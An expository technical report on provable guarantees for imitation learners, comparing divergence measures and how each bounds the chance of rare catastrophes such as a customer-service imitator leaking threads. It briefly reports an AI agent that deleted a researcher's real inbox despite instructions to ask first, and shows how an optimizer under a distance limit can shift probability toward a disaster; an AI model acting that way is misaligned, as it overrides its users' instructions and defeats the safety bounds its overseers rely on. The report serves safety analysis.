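# Formal guarantees for imitation learners that match a demonstrator's distribution

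## What a guarantee about an imitator claims

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns to act from records of what someone else did in each situation. The system receives no score for doing well. Engineers have applied the method to self-driving cars, helicopters, robot arms and video games. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) note in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that the standard way of training a model to predict text is a case of the same procedure. Developers also often train agents that work in a computer's command line by recording a stronger model doing the tasks and training a weaker model to act as the stronger one did, which *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) treats as imitation learning.

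Some of these learners provably stay close to the demonstrator they copy. Closeness is measured as the distance between two probability distributions, one over what happens when the demonstrator acts and one over what happens when the learner acts in its place.

### The parts of the problem

Suppose a company wants a program to answer its customer email as a certain employee would. The employee reads a message, looks up an order, perhaps issues a refund, and writes a reply. In the theory, the employee is the *demonstrator* and the program is the *imitator*. Many papers call the demonstrator an "expert", but the demonstrator need not be skilled, and Foster and colleagues stress that the demonstrator's behavior may be arbitrary.

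The employee and the program each follow a *policy*, a rule that gives the probability of every action after every history. The rule uses probabilities because the same person might answer the same complaint with a refund on Monday and a voucher on Tuesday. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, let the policy depend on the whole history. Other papers let it depend only on a current "state", a summary of whatever matters for the future. The second setting includes the first, since the whole history can always serve as the state.

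Everything outside the policy, including the customers, the mail server and the refund system, is the *environment*. It returns a new observation after each action, also with some randomness. The full sequence of observations and actions in one run is a *trajectory*, and its number of steps is the *horizon*, H. A run might be one support thread, with a dozen steps between the complaint and the last reply.

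A policy and an environment together fix the probability of every trajectory. Write π for the policy, μ for the environment, o for observations and a for actions. Then

$$P^{\pi}(o_1,a_1,\dots,o_H,a_H)=\prod_{t=1}^{H}\mu(o_t\mid o_1,a_1,\dots,a_{t-1})\;\pi(a_t\mid o_1,a_1,\dots,o_t).$$

If the company replaces the employee with the program, only the π factors change. The μ factors cancel in the ratio of the two probabilities, so the imitator doesn't have to learn how customers behave. This assumes that customers and software respond to an action in the same way whoever took it, a condition that Cohen and colleagues call fairness. The condition fails if a customer can tell that a machine wrote the reply and answers differently for that reason.

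Real companies would probably record many employees. In April 2026 Meta began installing software on its US employees' work computers to capture mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and some screenshots as training data for agents (Roytburg, 2026, *Meta will start tracking employees’ screens and keystrokes to train AI tools*). Meta later suspended the program after staff protested and an engineer discovered that people across the company could access the data. It has not explained whether it trained any model on the recordings, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). Formally, a pool of employees is still a single demonstrator, whose policy is to draw one person at random at the start of a run and then act as that person would. Its chance of causing a disaster is the average of the chances for everyone in the pool, including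 careless employees.

### Behavior cloning and the log loss

The plainest way to build an imitator is *behavior cloning*, which turns imitation into prediction. The company collects n runs of the employee at work. Each step of each run supplies a history and the action the employee took next, and the learner picks the policy that found those actions least surprising:

$$\hat\pi=\arg\min_{\pi\in\Pi}\;\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t=1}^{H}\log\frac{1}{\pi(a^i_t\mid h^i_t)}.$$

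Here h is the history up to that step, i numbers the runs, and Π is the set of policies the learner can represent, such as those given by all the settings of a neural network's weights. Each term of the sum is a *log loss*, which depends on the probability the policy gave to the employee's actual choice. The loss is 0 if that probability was 1, 0.69 if it was one half, 4.6 if it was one hundredth, and infinite if it was 0.

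So the log loss penalizes an imitator heavily for excluding something the employee does, but much less for including something the employee never does. An action the employee never takes isn't in the records, so giving it some probability raises the loss only by leaving less for the recorded actions. If the program gives "forward this thread to an outside address" a probability of one in a thousand at every step, the loss rises by about 0.001 per step. Over a run of 100 steps, the added loss is about 0.1, and the program has nearly a one in ten chance of forwarding the thread.

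The formula sums logarithms over individual actions, and a sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a product. The environment's factors in a trajectory's probability do not depend on π, so minimizing the sum selects the policy that makes the entire recorded trajectories most probable. Log-loss behavior cloning is therefore maximum likelihood estimation of the demonstrator's distribution over trajectories. Foster and colleagues build their analysis on this observation.

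### Single actions and whole runs

An imitator's mismatch rate is a simpler measure that can be badly misleading about safety, for several separate reasons. It is the fraction of steps in the employee's records at which the program would have acted differently.

An imitator can match how often the employee takes each action and still produce runs that the employee never would. Suppose the employee grants half of all refund requests, writing "approved" and sending the money, and otherwise writes "declined" and sends nothing. A program that tossed one coin to choose the letter and another to decide the payment would match the frequency of each action exactly. Yet in a quarter of its runs it would write "approved" and send nothing, and in another quarter it would write "declined" and send the money. A comparison that takes the history into account would catch this particular fault, because the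 employee never pays after writing "declined".

Taking the history into account is not enough if all the histories come from the employee. After its first mistake, the program may be in a situation that the records don't contain, and it has not been trained to recover. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) summarizes the classic worst case, due to Ross and Bagnell. If the demonstrator's policy is deterministic and the imitator errs with probability ε per step, the total loss over a run of H steps can grow as εH². The probability of a mistake during the run is up to about εH, and the first mistake can lead to losses on up to H steps. With ε at one in a thousand and runs of 100 steps, as many as one run in ten contains a mistake, and the average loss can reach about ten steps per run, compared with a tenth of a step if each mistake affected only the step where it occurred.

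The distribution of errors within a run also matters, because the same average error rate per step can produce quite different runs. Shyamal Anadkat, a former OpenAI engineer, told Goldman (2026) in an interview for *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* that a system with 95% accuracy per step "becomes chaotic" over 20 steps. If errors were independent, about 36% of such runs would have none. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, calls independence a useful null model and not a confirmed law, and *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) reports errors that are far from independent. In software engineering, the agents' next step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. For computer use, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. (The study counted mistakes at the task, not departures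 from a demonstrator, but the same arithmetic applies.) If the chance of an error depends only on whether the previous step was right, the software figures imply that about 4.8% of all steps are wrong. Independent errors at that rate would leave 37% of 20-step runs free of errors, whereas errors clustered as in the study would leave 54% free of errors and concentrate the mistakes in the remaining runs.

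Finally, rare events barely affect an average. A program might act just as the employee would in 99,999 steps out of 100,000 and delete the mailbox in the remaining one. Its average error would be only 0.001% per step, but at 100 steps a run and 1,000 runs a day, it would delete about one mailbox a day.

For safety, we need to know the probability that a *run* contains something terrible. In probability theory an event is a set of outcomes, so here it is a set of trajectories, such as all those in which the mailbox disappears or one client's contract reaches another client. Some bad events are invisible at any single step, as when ten harmless replies together give away a secret. A large part of the appeal of using a distance between the demonstrator's and the imitator's trajectory distributions is that it covers all such events at once, including those nobody thought to write down. This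 distance also appears to be the natural target statistically. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) draws on Foster and colleagues' results to argue that, in the worst case, imitation learning is essentially learning the demonstrator's trajectory distribution in Hellinger distance, one of several measures of the gap between two distributions.

### Runs that restart and a life that does not

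Most theorems about imitation assume that the learner sees n independent runs, or *episodes*, each of which starts afresh, and their guarantee concerns one further run of the same kind. Cohen and colleagues illustrate the assumption with a driving program that gets a new car after every crash. The assumption does not hold for a program with only one car, or for their other example, a sales representative who emails possible clients. They write that a relationship with a real client "cannot be rebooted".

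The email assistant fits either description, depending on what counts as a run. If each support thread is a run and the threads do not affect one another, the company has thousands of episodes to learn from. But customers remember how the company treated them last year, and a leaked contract cannot be made secret again. If these lasting effects count, all the threads belong to one trajectory with a horizon in the millions, and the company will only ever see one such trajectory. An accurate simulator would help, since the program could go through many simulated trajectories before the real one, but Cohen and colleagues doubt that any simulation could cover the varied needs of real clients.

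Whether restarts are available changes what a theorem has to prove. With restarts, it makes sense to finish training and then deploy. Without them, the imitator has to keep learning while it works, so the theorem has to show that its errors are small over its whole lifetime, including the early part, and not only that they eventually shrink to zero. If a program loses the company's largest client in its first week and imitates the employee perfectly from the second month on, it is doing so in a situation the employee would never have reached.

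Restarting also means restarting in the *same* environment. In February 2026 Summer Yue, a safety researcher at Meta, described how an AI agent had handled a test inbox properly for weeks and then, in her real inbox, deleted everything despite instructions to ask first. The agent had lost the original instruction, as Goldman recounts. Yue's agent was not an imitator in the formal sense, and no theorem covered it, but weeks of good runs in one inbox were still poor evidence about runs in another. A few papers don't assume that the environment stays the same. For example, *Learning When to Stop* (2026) allows the environment's behavior to shift arbitrarily between training and use, and lets the learner abstain.

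### From closeness to safety

An employee who answers email almost never wipes the inbox. If the program's runs have nearly the same distribution as the employee's, the program should almost never wipe it either. That is the whole motive for these guarantees, and Cohen and Hutter, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, extend it to the largest scale, arguing that a program which did what no human has ever done would be a poor imitation of one. For a bad event B the hoped-for theorem has the form

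$$P^{\text{imitator}}(B)\;\le\; f\big(P^{\text{demonstrator}}(B),\,d\big),$$

where d is a distance between the two trajectory distributions and f is small when both of its inputs are small. How small depends on the choice of distance.

To get from "the employee almost never does this" to "the program will almost never do this", one needs five premises.

1. The learner can represent the demonstrator. Among the policies available to it is one that gives every action exactly the probability the employee would, after every history; the literature calls this *realizability*.
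2. The data and the training bring the imitator close. From the records the company actually has, the procedure arrives at a policy whose trajectories have nearly the employee's distribution.
3. The measure of closeness controls the bad event. A small distance must force the probability of a wiped inbox down, and not merely make average performance similar.
4. The demonstrator is safe in the situations that the imitator will meet. The employee would almost never wipe the inbox when faced with the mail, the software and the attempted frauds that the program will face.
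5. Nothing that anyone does afterwards breaks the bound. The company might, for example, train the finished program further to raise customer ratings, with a penalty for straying from the original, an arrangement of the kind that Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do*, examine.

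## Four ways to measure the distance between two behaviors

Let P be the demonstrator's probability distribution over outcomes and Q the imitator's. An outcome can be one action in one situation or an entire trajectory, and the same formulas apply to both. Most theorems about imitation use one of four measures of the difference between P and Q. One measure can be small and another infinite for the same pair of policies, mostly because of outcomes that one policy produces and the other never does.

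### The formulas

*Total variation* (TV) is the largest difference in probability that the two distributions give to any one event:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)=\max_B|P(B)-Q(B)|=\tfrac12\sum_x|P(x)-Q(x)|.$$

Total variation (TV) distance ranges from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions with no outcome in common. Suppose a fair coin toss decides whether an observer sees a run by the employee or by the program. The best possible observer identifies the source correctly with probability (1 + TV)/2, which is 55% when TV is 0.1.

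The *Kullback–Leibler divergence* (KL) has a direction, so it supplies two of the four measures:

$$\text{forward: }\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)},\qquad \text{reverse: }\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)=\sum_x Q(x)\log\frac{Q(x)}{P(x)}.$$

Both KL divergences range from 0 to infinity and are measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. Cohen and colleagues explain KL as the evidence an observer expects to gain about whether the employee or the program is at the keyboard. Each action multiplies the observer's odds by the ratio of the probabilities that the employee and the program would take it. Forward KL is the average evidence for "employee" while the employee acts, and reverse KL is the average evidence for "program" while the program acts. With a finite set of actions, KL is infinite exactly when whoever is acting might take an action that the other never would, which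 would tell the observer for certain who is at the keyboard.

*Squared Hellinger distance* compares square roots of probabilities:

$$H^2(P,Q)=\sum_x\big(\sqrt{P(x)}-\sqrt{Q(x)}\big)^2=2-2\sum_x\sqrt{P(x)\,Q(x)}.$$

The squared Hellinger distance, H², ranges from 0 to 2. Up to a constant factor, an observer needs 1/H² independent samples to tell the two distributions apart. Foster and colleagues use the same formula as this report, but *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* multiplies it by one half, so a bound of 0.01 in that paper is a bound of 0.02 here.

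Some later results need two stricter measures. The *maximum probability ratio* is the largest value of Q(x)/P(x), the greatest factor by which the imitator raises the probability of any outcome. The *chi-squared divergence* is

$$\chi^2(Q\,\|\,P)=\sum_x\frac{(Q(x)-P(x))^2}{P(x)},$$

which equals the average of Q(x)/P(x) over the imitator's own outcomes, minus 1.

### One demonstrator, two faulty imitators

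Suppose that when a customer complains about a late parcel, the employee grants a refund 90% of the time and offers a voucher 10% of the time. The employee could also forward the customer's thread to an outside address, but never does.

The *refund-only program* always grants a refund, so it omits something the employee does. The *leaking program* acts exactly as the employee would nine times out of ten and forwards the thread the other time, which the employee never does. Its probabilities are therefore 0.81, 0.09 and 0.10.

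| Measure | Range | Refund-only program | Leaking program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0 to 1 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Forward KL | 0 to ∞ | ∞ | 0.105 |
| Reverse KL | 0 to ∞ | 0.105 | ∞ |
| Squared Hellinger | 0 to 2 | 0.103 | 0.103 |
| Maximum ratio Q/P | 1 to ∞ | 1.11 | ∞ |
| Chi-squared of Q from P | 0 to ∞ | 0.111 | ∞ |

Total variation and Hellinger distance give the two programs identical scores, although a company would much rather deploy one that is too generous with refunds than one that leaks customer data. Forward KL ranks the leaking program as closer to the demonstrator, which is the opposite of the company's preference. Reverse KL, the maximum ratio and chi-squared are infinite for the leak and small for the missing voucher.

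The value 0.105 is −log 0.9 in both places. *CoDMD* (2026), a paper on fast video generation, proves more generally that if a demonstrator's behavior is a mixture of non-overlapping parts and the imitator reproduces one part perfectly and nothing else, the reverse KL is −log of that part's weight. Dropping half of the employee's behavior gives a reverse KL of 0.69 nats. Even a program that reproduced only a habit the employee shows one time in a hundred would score 4.6, which is large but finite.

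An imitator's average log loss on the employee's choices equals the forward KL plus the employee's unpredictability, or *entropy*, which no imitator can remove. The employee's entropy in this example is 0.325 nats, so a perfect copy would have an average loss of 0.325. The leaking program's average loss is 0.430, and the refund-only program's becomes infinite once the records include a voucher.

Zero probability is a strong assumption about a person, so suppose instead that the employee forwards a thread once in a million complaints. The leaking program's reverse KL drops from infinity to about 1.06 nats, even though the program forwards threads 100,000 times as often as the employee does. The logarithm turns the factor of 100,000 into 11.5, and the average weights that by 10%, the share of cases in which the program forwards a thread. The maximum ratio is 100,000 and chi-squared is about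 10,000. These differences determine how well each measure bounds the probability of rare events.

Whether a fault counts as an omission or an addition can depend on the history. Suppose the employee always consults a manager before a refund above $1,000. A program that skips the consultation omits a step, but it also produces a run that the employee never would, so the reverse KL over whole runs is infinite.

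### How the measures bound one another

The standard inequalities are

$$\tfrac12H^2\le \mathrm{TV}\le H\sqrt{1-\tfrac{H^2}{4}},\qquad \mathrm{TV}\le\sqrt{\tfrac12\mathrm{KL}},\qquad H^2\le\mathrm{KL}.$$

The bound on TV by the square root of KL is called *Pinsker's inequality*. Both this bound and the bound on H² hold for KL in either direction, so a proof can use whichever direction is smaller. For the leaking program, Pinsker's inequality with the forward KL gives TV ≤ 0.23, while the true TV is 0.10.

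TV and Hellinger distance always go to zero together, but H² can lie anywhere between roughly TV² and 2·TV, depending on the kind of fault. For example, the leaking program has a TV of 0.1 from the employee, and so does a program that grants refunds 60% of the time where the employee grants them 50% of the time. But H² is about 0.103 for the leaking program and only about 0.010 for the one with the shifted refund rate. An observer would need something like a hundred complaints to notice the shift, but only about ten to catch the leak.

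For the stricter measures the order is

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)\le\log\big(1+\chi^2(Q\,\|\,P)\big)\le\log\max_x\frac{Q(x)}{P(x)}.$$

These implications do not hold in reverse in general. If the leaking program forwarded one thread in a billion, its TV from the original employee would be one billionth, but its reverse KL would still be infinite. A partial converse holds when P gives every outcome at least some probability p > 0: KL(Q‖P) ≤ log(1 + 2·TV²/p). For whole trajectories, p is usually too small for this bound to be useful.

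None of these measures increases when an observer sees only part of each outcome or lumps several outcomes together. So a small distance between summaries of two behaviors doesn't imply a small distance between the behaviors themselves, which matters for almost every practical method.

### Adding up over a run

KL has a *chain rule*. If π is the demonstrator's policy and π̂ the imitator's, then over a run of H steps

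$$\mathrm{KL}(P^{\pi}\,\|\,P^{\hat\pi})=\sum_{t=1}^{H}\mathbb E_{h_t\sim\pi}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid h_t)\,\|\,\hat\pi(\cdot\mid h_t)\big)\Big].$$

When we take the ratio of two trajectory probabilities, the environment's factors cancel, leaving a product of per-step ratios that the logarithm turns into a sum. The KL divergence averages this sum over histories drawn from the policy that is its first argument. For forward KL, these are the demonstrator's histories, which are the ones in the company's records. For reverse KL, they are the imitator's, so computing it requires running the imitator and then finding out how probable each of its actions would have been under the demonstrator's policy.

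If the leaking program handles 20 separate complaints in a run, its forward KL is 20 × 0.105, or 2.1 nats. Pinsker's inequality then gives only TV ≤ 1.03, which is true of any two distributions. The bound from the *Bretagnolle–Huber inequality*, TV ≤ √(1 − e^(−KL)), stays below 1 however large KL grows, and is 0.94 here. The true TV is 0.88, the chance of at least one leak in 20 complaints.

TV doesn't add up across steps in this way, partly because it can't exceed 1. Even when the steps are independent, the per-step TVs don't determine the TV of the run. The leaking program and the program with the shifted refund rate both have a TV of 0.1 on a single complaint, but after two complaints the values are 0.19 and 0.11, and after ten they are 0.65 and 0.26. They differ because positive and negative differences in probability can cancel when steps combine, and how much they cancel depends on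 more than their size. However, the TV of a run is at most the number of steps times the average per-step TV along the learner's own path. *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (Ke, Choudhury and colleagues, 2019) uses this bound.

Squared Hellinger distance comes closer to adding up. For independent steps the overlaps multiply:

$$1-\tfrac12H^2_{\text{run}}=\prod_{t}\big(1-\tfrac12H^2_t\big).$$

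Over ten complaints, the leaking program has an H² of 0.82, whereas adding the values for each complaint would give 1.03. When later actions depend on earlier ones, the product rule fails too. The overlap at each step must then be averaged over histories weighted in proportion to √(P·Q), and neither the demonstrator nor the imitator generates histories with those frequencies. Proofs about long runs therefore often add up the per-step differences in KL and convert the total to TV or Hellinger distance at the end.

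The maximum ratio compounds with each complaint. For the refund-only program, it is 1.11 on one complaint and about 37,600 on a run of 100, reached on the single trajectory in which every customer gets a refund.

### KL has no triangle inequality

Total variation and Hellinger distance (the square root of H²) satisfy the triangle inequality: the distance from A to C is at most the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C. KL does not always satisfy it, as Cohen and colleagues prove in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* using three policies that choose between acting and not acting.

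The trusted policy τ never takes the action. The base policy β, an imitation of τ, takes it with probability ε/2 for some small ε. The proposed policy π, which a developer has trained further from β, is identical to β. Then

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\beta)=0,\qquad \mathrm{KL}(\tau\,\|\,\beta)=-\log(1-\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2})\le\varepsilon,\qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\tau)=\infty.$$

With ε at 0.01, the imitator leaks a thread once in 200 chances and lies within 0.005 nats of an employee who never does.

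Training on the demonstrator's records makes the KL from demonstrator to imitator small, and later training usually includes a penalty that limits the KL from the new policy to the imitator. Both divergences have the imitator as their second argument, so neither measures how the new policy compares with the demonstrator. This matters a great deal when optimizing a policy while keeping it close to an imitator.

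Reversing the first divergence would remove the infinity in this example, but the triangle inequality would still fail. If the trusted policy acts with probability one in a billion, the base policy with one in a thousand and the proposed policy with one in ten, the KL from proposed to base is 0.37 and the KL from base to trusted is 0.013. The KL from proposed to trusted is 1.75, more than four times the sum of the other two.

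### Which distance a training method controls

With unlimited data, maximum likelihood finds the policy with the smallest forward KL from the demonstrator. With limited data, the theorems usually bound Hellinger distance instead, because missing one rare action can make forward KL infinite. Suppose the employee offers a voucher once in a thousand complaints and the company has recorded 100 complaints. There is a 90% chance that the records contain no voucher, in which case the best-fitting policy never offers one. Its forward KL is infinite, but its H² from the employee is only 0.001. Foster and colleagues note that Hellinger distance permits guarantees even though the log loss has no upper limit. A Bayesian imitator, which averages over many candidate policies, does limit forward KL, because it always gives some weight to candidates that fit the data.

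Reverse KL is the natural objective when the learner can compute the probability P(x) that the target distribution assigns to each of its own outputs. In *variational* methods, which fit a tractable distribution Q to a distribution P that is hard to sample from, the learner draws outcomes from Q and lowers the average of log Q − log P. A language model serving as demonstrator can supply P(x), but a human employee can only show what they would do and can't report how probable that action was.

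Adversarial imitation gets around this by training a discriminator to tell the demonstrator's behavior from the imitator's. Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu (2019), in *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods*, sorted the main algorithms by the divergence each one minimizes. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), the best known, minimizes the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*, along with a term that rewards varied behavior:

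$$\mathrm{JS}(P,Q)=\tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,M)+\tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,M),\qquad M=\tfrac12(P+Q).$$

The Jensen-Shannon divergence ranges from 0 to log 2 and stays the same if P and Q are swapped. Both programs in the three-action example score 0.036. The related method adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) minimizes reverse KL.

In both algorithms, however, P and Q are occupancy measures rather than distributions over trajectories. An occupancy measure records how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there. Ke and colleagues prove that the divergence between occupancy measures is never larger than the divergence between trajectory distributions. They also note that a discriminator from a restricted class gives only a lower bound on the divergence between occupancy measures. For both reasons, the value that adversarial training minimizes can be smaller than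 the divergence between trajectory distributions.

### Forward against reverse in practice

If the learner can represent the demonstrator exactly, forward and reverse KL both reach zero at the same policy, so the choice between them affects only how training reaches that policy. The debate over which to use is mainly about learners that cannot represent the demonstrator exactly. Ke and colleagues describe a demonstrator who steers left around a tree half the time and right the other half, and a learner that can only choose a steering angle from a bell curve of fixed width. Minimizing forward KL centers the curve between the two paths, so the vehicle hits the tree, while minimizing reverse KL makes the learner pick one side. Researchers therefore call forward KL "mode-covering" and reverse KL "mode-seeking." *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods* (2020)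 reports that it was common by then to argue that reverse KL is the safer choice for imitation.

Ghasemipour and colleagues tested whether the direction of the KL divergence explains why adversarial methods beat behavior cloning when demonstrations are few. They built a version of AIRL that minimizes forward KL and compared it with standard AIRL and behavior cloning on four simulated walking and running robots, using 4, 16 or 32 demonstrations and keeping only every twentieth step. On the HalfCheetah robot with four demonstrations, behavior cloning scored −62, AIRL 8,043 and the forward-KL version 7,924. Since changing the direction made so little difference, they credited the gain to matching the states that the demonstrator visits. These demonstrators did not switch between distinct styles, so the result doesn't count against Ke and colleagues' tree example. Ghasemipour and colleagues left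 open whether mode-seeking helps when demonstrators do switch.

The same question also arises in *distillation*, where a "student" language model learns to imitate a "teacher". In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher scores each token (a word or piece of a word). Reverse KL is a common choice for this, according to *E²-OPSD* (2026). Reverse KL tends to be mode-seeking, but this is not guaranteed. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) shows that forward KL makes the student's choices more varied than the teacher's. Reverse KL makes them less varied at first, but in theory the effect reverses once the gap between student and teacher is large enough. The paper's experiments with large language models showed no such reversal on average.

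Some recent methods also mix the two directions of KL. *Rethinking Reverse KL as Adaptive Entropy Distillation* (2026) describes a variant that draws the histories from the student but compares the next token by forward KL. By the chain rule, forward KL over whole texts needs the teacher's histories, so the sum of these per-token terms is not the KL between the two distributions over texts in either direction. Applying Pinsker's inequality at each step still turns the sum into a bound on the TV between whole runs, as in Ke and colleagues' account of DAgger, an algorithm in which the demonstrator shows what to do in situations the learner has reached.

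A language model selects from many thousands of tokens, so *E²-OPSD* compares student and teacher only on the teacher's most probable tokens and groups the rest into one bucket. This shortcut matters more for rare events, because it merges the improbable tokens, and merging outcomes can lower a divergence but never raise it. If the student moves all of the bucket's probability from harmless tokens to one dangerous token, the measured divergence does not change.

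## From a distance bound to the chance of a rare catastrophe

Suppose the employee sends a customer's thread to an outside address about once in a billion runs, and a theorem guarantees that the program's distribution over runs is within 0.01 of the employee's. Depending on which distance measure the theorem uses, the program could leak a thread as often as once in a hundred runs, or only slightly more often than the employee does.

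### Reducing whole runs to two outcomes

Let B be a bad event that the demonstrator causes with probability p and the imitator with probability q. If we record only whether B happened, comparing the two is like comparing two biased coins. By the *data-processing inequality*, grouping outcomes together never increases a divergence. *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (2012) proves this for the Rényi divergences, which include KL and the logarithm of the maximum ratio, and which give Hellinger distance and chi-squared after a change of scale. So if d bounds the divergence between the two distributions over whole runs, it also bounds the divergence between the two coins, and we can solve for the largest q it allows.

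For total variation the distance between the coins is |q − p|, which gives q ≤ p + d.

For forward KL the condition is

$$p\log\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}\le d.$$

The first term contains the ratio between the two leak rates, but its weight is p, which is one in a billion. Without that term the condition becomes −log(1 − q) ≤ d, so q can reach about 1 − e^(−d), just under d.

Squared Hellinger distance is a sum of squares, one of which is (√q − √p)², so q ≤ (√p + √d)². When p is tiny, this bound is again about d.

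Reverse KL puts the weight on the imitator's own rate:

$$q\log\frac{q}{p}+(1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{1-p}\le d.$$

The second term is never below −q, so q·(log(q/p) − 1) ≤ d. Repeated guessing finds the largest q that satisfies this. With d = 0.01 and p = 10⁻⁹, a first guess of q = 0.001 makes the bracket 12.8, which gives q = 0.01/12.8 = 0.00078. Putting that back in gives 0.00080, and the exact condition gives a maximum of 0.00079.

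A chi-squared bound of d gives q ≤ p + √(d·p(1 − p)). If the maximum ratio is C, every trajectory in B is at most C times as likely under the imitator as under the demonstrator, and summing the probabilities over B gives q ≤ C·p.

### The numbers for a one-in-a-billion event

The table assumes p is one in a billion. The last column gives the bound needed to guarantee that q is at most one in a million.

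| Measure | Largest q under a bound of 0.01 | Increase over the employee | Bound needed for q ≤ 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.0100 | 10,000,000 times | 0.0000010 |
| Forward KL | 0.00995 | 9,950,000 times | 0.0000010 |
| Squared Hellinger | 0.00998 | 9,980,000 times | 0.0000009 |
| Reverse KL | 0.00079 | 790,000 times | 0.0000059 |
| Chi-squared of Q from P | 0.0000032 | 3,200 times | 0.0010 |
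| Maximum ratio Q/P (bound of 1.01) | 0.00000000101 | 1.01 times | 1,000 |

Reverse KL improves on total variation by a factor of about 13, which is small next to the factor of ten million between the first row and the last. The gain is small because the reverse KL bound depends on p only through a logarithm. At p = 10⁻¹⁰⁰, a reverse KL of 0.01 nats still allows the program to leak in one run out of 22,000, although at p = 0 it would allow no leaks. The event bound that Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove for their querying imitator also shrinks only with a power of log(1/p).

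Larger bounds quickly become useless here. A bound of one nat of reverse KL allows a leak in 5.9% of runs, and a bound of log(1/p), or 20.7 nats, allows one in every run. Keeping the chance of a leak to one in a million requires a bound of 0.0000059 nats for the whole run, or about 0.00000006 nats per step if spread evenly over 100 steps.

The limit on q also depends on how it is derived. Applying Pinsker's inequality to a reverse KL of 0.01 gives a total variation of at most 0.071, and so q ≤ 7.1%. The direct calculation gives a limit about 90 times lower.

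The measures between KL and the maximum ratio have been useful in the theory of privacy. Differential privacy limits how much one person's record can change the distribution of a published result, and so limits how much it can raise the chance of any "bad outcome". Mironov (2017), in *Rényi Differential Privacy*, generalized this to Rényi divergences of order α > 1. A divergence of ε gives

$$q\le\big(e^{\varepsilon}\,p\big)^{(\alpha-1)/\alpha}.$$

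As α approaches 1, where the divergence becomes KL, the exponent goes to zero and the bound becomes empty. As α goes to infinity it becomes the ratio bound. With ε = 0.01 and p one in a billion, order 2 allows q up to 0.000032 and order 10 allows about 8 in a billion. (Order 2 is chi-squared on another scale. Mironov's formula ignores everything outside B, which is why it is ten times looser than the figure in the table.)

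Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, apply the ratio bound to models that might reproduce copyrighted work. They compare a model with a "safe" one trained without access to the work. If no output is more than 2^k times as likely as under the safe model, then copying is also at most 2^k times as likely. They also prove a KL version, in which a divergence of k bits gives q ≤ 2^((1+ε)k)·p + δ, assuming that the log-ratio stays within a fraction ε of its average except with probability δ. The added δ is a problem for rare events. An imitator that reaches the reverse-KL limit of 0.00079 in the table has a log-ratio of 13.6 in the runs with a leak and slightly below zero in all the others, so δ has to cover the leaks themselves.

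### An imitator that spends its whole allowance on the leak

Better mathematics cannot lower the figures in the table, because some imitator attains each of them. Take the leaking program on a single complaint, with a general probability ε in place of its one in ten, and an employee who leaks with probability p. The program's leak rate is

$$q=(1-\varepsilon)\,p+\varepsilon=p+\varepsilon(1-p).$$

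The total variation distance from the employee is also ε(1 − p), because the program shifts that much probability from other actions to the leak. So q equals p + d exactly. When d is 0.01, the program copies the employee perfectly in 99 runs out of 100 and leaks in the other one.

The same construction, with a different ε, attains the limits for the other measures. It scales the probabilities of all the harmless actions by one common factor, so an observer who sees only whether a leak occurred can tell the program from the employee as well as one who sees the exact action.

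A learner's mistakes don't particularly tend to fall where they do the most harm, but an optimizer might concentrate its deviations there. Cohen and colleagues prove in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that if a policy maximizes a reward subject to a limit on total variation from a base policy, only actions that are optimal for the reward gain probability. This holds even if the base policy copies the trusted demonstrator perfectly. If the reward is slightly wrong and its optimum is a disaster, the optimizer shifts as much probability to the disaster as the limit allows.

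### Bounded losses and unbounded harms

Many theorems about imitation concern average reward instead of particular events. Foster and colleagues assume that the total reward in a run lies between 0 and R, and their bounds grow with R. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) point out that when the state records the whole history, the largest possible shortfall in average reward, over all reward functions with R = 1, equals the total variation between the two trajectory distributions. A guarantee that covers every bounded reward is therefore a rescaled total variation bound, and it allows the same ten-million-fold increase in leaks.

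Suppose an ordinary bad reply costs the company at most $100. A total variation of 0.01 then limits the extra loss to $1 per run on average. But if a leak costs $100 million, R has to be $100 million, and the same total variation allows an average extra loss of $1 million per run. By comparison, the employee's own leaks cost an average of ten cents per run. An analyst could keep R at $100 by capping all losses there, but the calculation would then count the leak as a $100 loss. If the harm has no upper limit, no finite R exists and the theorem gives no limit on average harm.

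Foster and colleagues also prove a finer bound, whose leading term depends on how much the demonstrator's total reward varies between runs. In this example, if only leaks cost money and the squared Hellinger distance is 0.01, the leading term is at most about $775. But the bound also has a second term, proportional to R times the squared Hellinger distance times a logarithmic factor, which is on the order of $1 million or more.

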